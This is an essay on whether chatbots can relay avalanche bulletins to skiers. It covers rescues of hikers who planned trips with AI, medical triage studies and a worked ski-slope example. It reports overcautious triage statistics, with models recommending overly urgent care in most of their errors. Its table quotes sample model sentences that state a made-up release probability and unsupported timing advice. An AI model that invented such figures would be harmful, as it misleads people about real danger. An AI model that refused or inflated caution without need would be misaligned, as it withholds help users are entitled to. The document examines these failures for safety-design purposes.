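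A skier may think a fluent answer about her own slope is better founded than the bulletin, even though the model has no more information about the snow. Language models still make mistakes about positions and directions in images. Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, describes a man at a Mount Shasta trailhead whose AI-generated map showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. A skier with a map like that could mistake a northern slope for a southern one.

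### Rescues after planning with a chatbot

At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers called for help on Mount Shasta, in California, after planning their climb with Google's chatbot Gemini. They left camp at 3 am and reached the summit at about 7 pm, seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. They got lost in the dark, and one injured his knee. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office, which called their reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep" because the amounts of food and water it recommended were far too small.

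Nick Meyers, who runs the local avalanche center, was less critical of the chatbot. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), he said it "wasn't terrible information" and that the hikers had made bad decisions on the mountain. Both accounts can be true. A cautious adviser would have allowed for novices taking longer than planned, because food for an eight-hour climb isn't enough for a night out.

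Other cases are even harder to blame on AI. In October 2026, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a cliff on Crown Mountain in British Columbia, and many headlines mentioned that he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He told reporters he had spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails (Haro, 2026, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*). He had used Claude mostly for other preparations, such as packing.

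A 2025 rescue on Unnecessary Mountain near Vancouver is the case closest to an avalanche bulletin's purpose, because the hikers didn't know the current conditions. A route description that is correct in July can be dangerous in April. *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* (Landymore) reports that two people wearing flat-soled sneakers ran into spring snow, and rescuers had to bring them boots. *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (OECD, 2025) lists the rescue as an AI incident.

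These stories don't show that chatbots make accidents more common. The share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who said they used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, yet Peterson found no clear rise in rescues. Mount Shasta was heading for an average year, with about a dozen rescues. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, on pace for about 385 for the full year, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. But a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in such small numbers. Nobody has counted the people who planned with a chatbot and came home safely. The same gap made accident records misleading before researchers had GPS tracks.

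### What happened when patients asked a chatbot

The closest controlled test comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

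When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The result on urgency matters more for skiers, because they also have to choose what to do. The gap between the models alone and people using them was only about 12 percentage points for urgency, much smaller than for naming conditions. But the models alone were also much less reliable at judging urgency.

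Both the people and the models contributed to the problems in these conversations. People often left out important symptoms, as a skier might forget to mention the cliff above her route. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but people didn't always recognise it among the other suggestions or include it in their answer. Small differences in wording could also greatly change a model's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

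The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Researchers have tested newer ones on similar decisions, but without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too cautious in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

Some of these errors may come from the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They were right 63.6% of the time in a constrained exam format and 70.1% of the time when the questions resembled a patient's message. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 got 4 of 25 trials right when it had to choose from four lettered options, and all 25 when it could answer freely. The patient-style questions also came with different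 background instructions, so the wording alone may not explain the overall improvement.

Other models erred mainly towards caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, the models recommended more urgent care than necessary in 88% of their mistakes. With ordinary instructions, they recognised both emergency cases every time but identified only 13.4% of the cases that needed no professional care. Instructions modelled on how experienced people recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%, but the models then missed an emergency in 2% of trials. Two emergency cases are too few to estimate how often models miss emergencies.

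Skiers would soon learn to ignore an avalanche chatbot that advised against almost every tour. If its developers made it more permissive, it might approve a few deadly tours.

### A north-facing slope at level 3

Suppose three friends want to ski a north-facing slope at 2,500 metres on Saturday. Its steepest part is 35 degrees. The bulletin, issued at 5 pm on Friday, gives 3-Considerable with wind slabs as the avalanche problem. The core zone covers slopes facing north-west through north to east, above 2,200 metres. A relayed answer could read:

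> The bulletin issued at 5 pm on Friday gives a danger level of 3-Considerable until 5 pm on Saturday. The main problem is wind slabs on slopes facing north-west through north to east, above 2,200 metres. A single skier can trigger an avalanche in some places there. It's worth checking for an update before you leave.

Every factual statement here comes from the bulletin, but the friends still have to work out that their slope is in the core zone. In a plan-specific answer, a chatbot can tell them so and suggest an otherwise identical neighbouring slope whose steepest part is 30 degrees. The table breaks down such an answer sentence by sentence. A chatbot might well add the last two sentences in the table, but it should leave them out.

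| Sentence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "Saturday's danger level is 3-Considerable, and wind slabs are the main problem." | The bulletin |
| "Your slope faces north at 2,500 metres, so it is in the core zone." | The bulletin and the map |
| "On Swiss ski tours, the risk on a 30-degree slope was about a fifth of the risk on a 35-degree slope, with everything else equal." | Measured relative risk |
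| "By Munter's rule, your group should avoid the steeper slope but could just accept the gentler one." | A published rule |
| "Your slope has a 3% chance of releasing." | Nothing |
| "You should be fine if you finish by noon." | Nothing |

The "fifth" comes from the Swiss route model, in which going from 30 to 35 degrees multiplies the risk by 4.9. For a group of three, Munter's method gives the steeper slope a value of 8 ÷ (3 × 2), or about 1.3, and the gentler one 8 ÷ (4 × 2), or 1, which is his limit. Citing the rule is better than saying "I would take the gentler slope", because the friends can check the calculation and decide whether they accept Munter's limit.

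The 3% has no source, since the bulletin contains no probability for a single slope. The bulletin also gives no reason to think that wind slabs will be safer in the morning, so the sentence about noon is unsupported too. It sounds more plausible than the 3% because it resembles something a guide would say, and it is sensible advice for wet snow.

A model could also go wrong by combining real figures. The Swiss data give a rough estimate of one death per 44,000 touring days at level 3. That average already includes time spent on steep slopes, so multiplying it by 4.9 for the steeper slope would count some of that risk twice.

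### What the model has to ask first

The model needs the place and date of the friends' trip to choose a bulletin. Many mountains share a name, and a large mountain may lie in two forecast regions. If the friends don't give a location, the model should request it rather than infer it from the language they write in.

To judge the plan, the model then needs the friends' exact route up and down, including which way each slope faces, how high and steep it is, and what lies above it. A GPS file is better than a description, because "the north side" of a mountain usually includes slopes facing north-east and north-west. If the friends can't provide this, the model should relay the bulletin and explain which slopes to look for on the map.

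Group size, training and rescue equipment also affect the friends' risk. If they are already on the mountain, the model should ask about fresh avalanches, cracks in the snow and whumpfs (the sound of a weak snow layer collapsing). Any of these is a reason to avoid steep slopes, even if the calculated risk is low.

A chatbot that asks for every detail at once could put people off. For vague medical questions, *CARE-Bench* recommends a few targeted questions and brief safety advice instead of a long answer that tries to cover every possibility. An avalanche chatbot could similarly ask for the location and route, and meanwhile tell users to stay off slopes steeper than 30 degrees and out from under them.

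Researchers can test whether a model asks the right questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), some conversations followed a fixed script that revealed the decisive facts whether or not the model asked for them. In others, a second language model played a patient who answered only what the first model asked. Researchers could likewise instruct a simulated skier to mention the cliff above the route only if asked. This would be an inexpensive first test, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the problems real people had.

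A language model could use existing route ratings instead of calculating the risk itself. The Petzl Foundation's *How to avoid avalanches?* (2026) reports that Skitourenguru, the route-rating website, covers 13,000 routes across the Alps. A chatbot could find the friends' route there, explain which section is red and why, and help them look for an alternative. The limits of the Swiss data would still apply.

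### When the forecast changes overnight

The friends get their answer on Friday evening. The wind is stronger than expected overnight, and on Saturday morning the forecasters raise the level to 4-High. Munter's rule now excludes even the gentler slope, which the chatbot had described as barely acceptable.

Revisions like this are a normal part of forecasting. AvalancheClarity can notify users of revisions to a bulletin they have already read. A chatbot that has given plan-specific advice needs a similar feature, because the plans affected by the change may appear only in its conversations. At the least, each answer should include the bulletin's publication and expiry times, and the chatbot should fetch the bulletin again if the conversation continues the next morning.

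A forecast that is updated more often than the official one can disagree with it. In the winter of 2025/26, the weather company OpenSnow introduced an automated avalanche model for the western United States, which is trained on the work of human forecasters and updated several times a day. It gives a danger rating and the avalanche problems for eight aspects and three elevations in each zone. OpenSnow compared its forecast with a local avalanche center's and found general agreement with "a few notable differences". If a chatbot finds two danger levels for the same slope, it should give the official one first and mention the disagreement. It should not average them, because that would produce a level that nobody had forecast.

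### Who answers for a mistake?

Public agencies mostly tell users to check AI answers themselves. Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* makes individuals responsible for verification, and Grand Teton tells visitors, "Your safety is your responsibility," according to Buckrail.

Expecting users to check a model's answer is reasonable when checking is easy. For example, anyone can look up whether a park allows camping at a certain spot. It is less reasonable when the user can't read the bulletin's language, or asked for help because she couldn't apply the bulletin to her route, since she would need the skill she lacks to check an answer about her plan.

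A developer who offers such answers should therefore do more than add a disclaimer. With the user's consent, the developer could store each answer with the version of the bulletin, the route and the facts the user gave. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the forecast was wrong, the model misread the map, or nobody asked about a cliff above the route. Warning services could also use these records to find which sentences in their bulletins models most often misinterpret.
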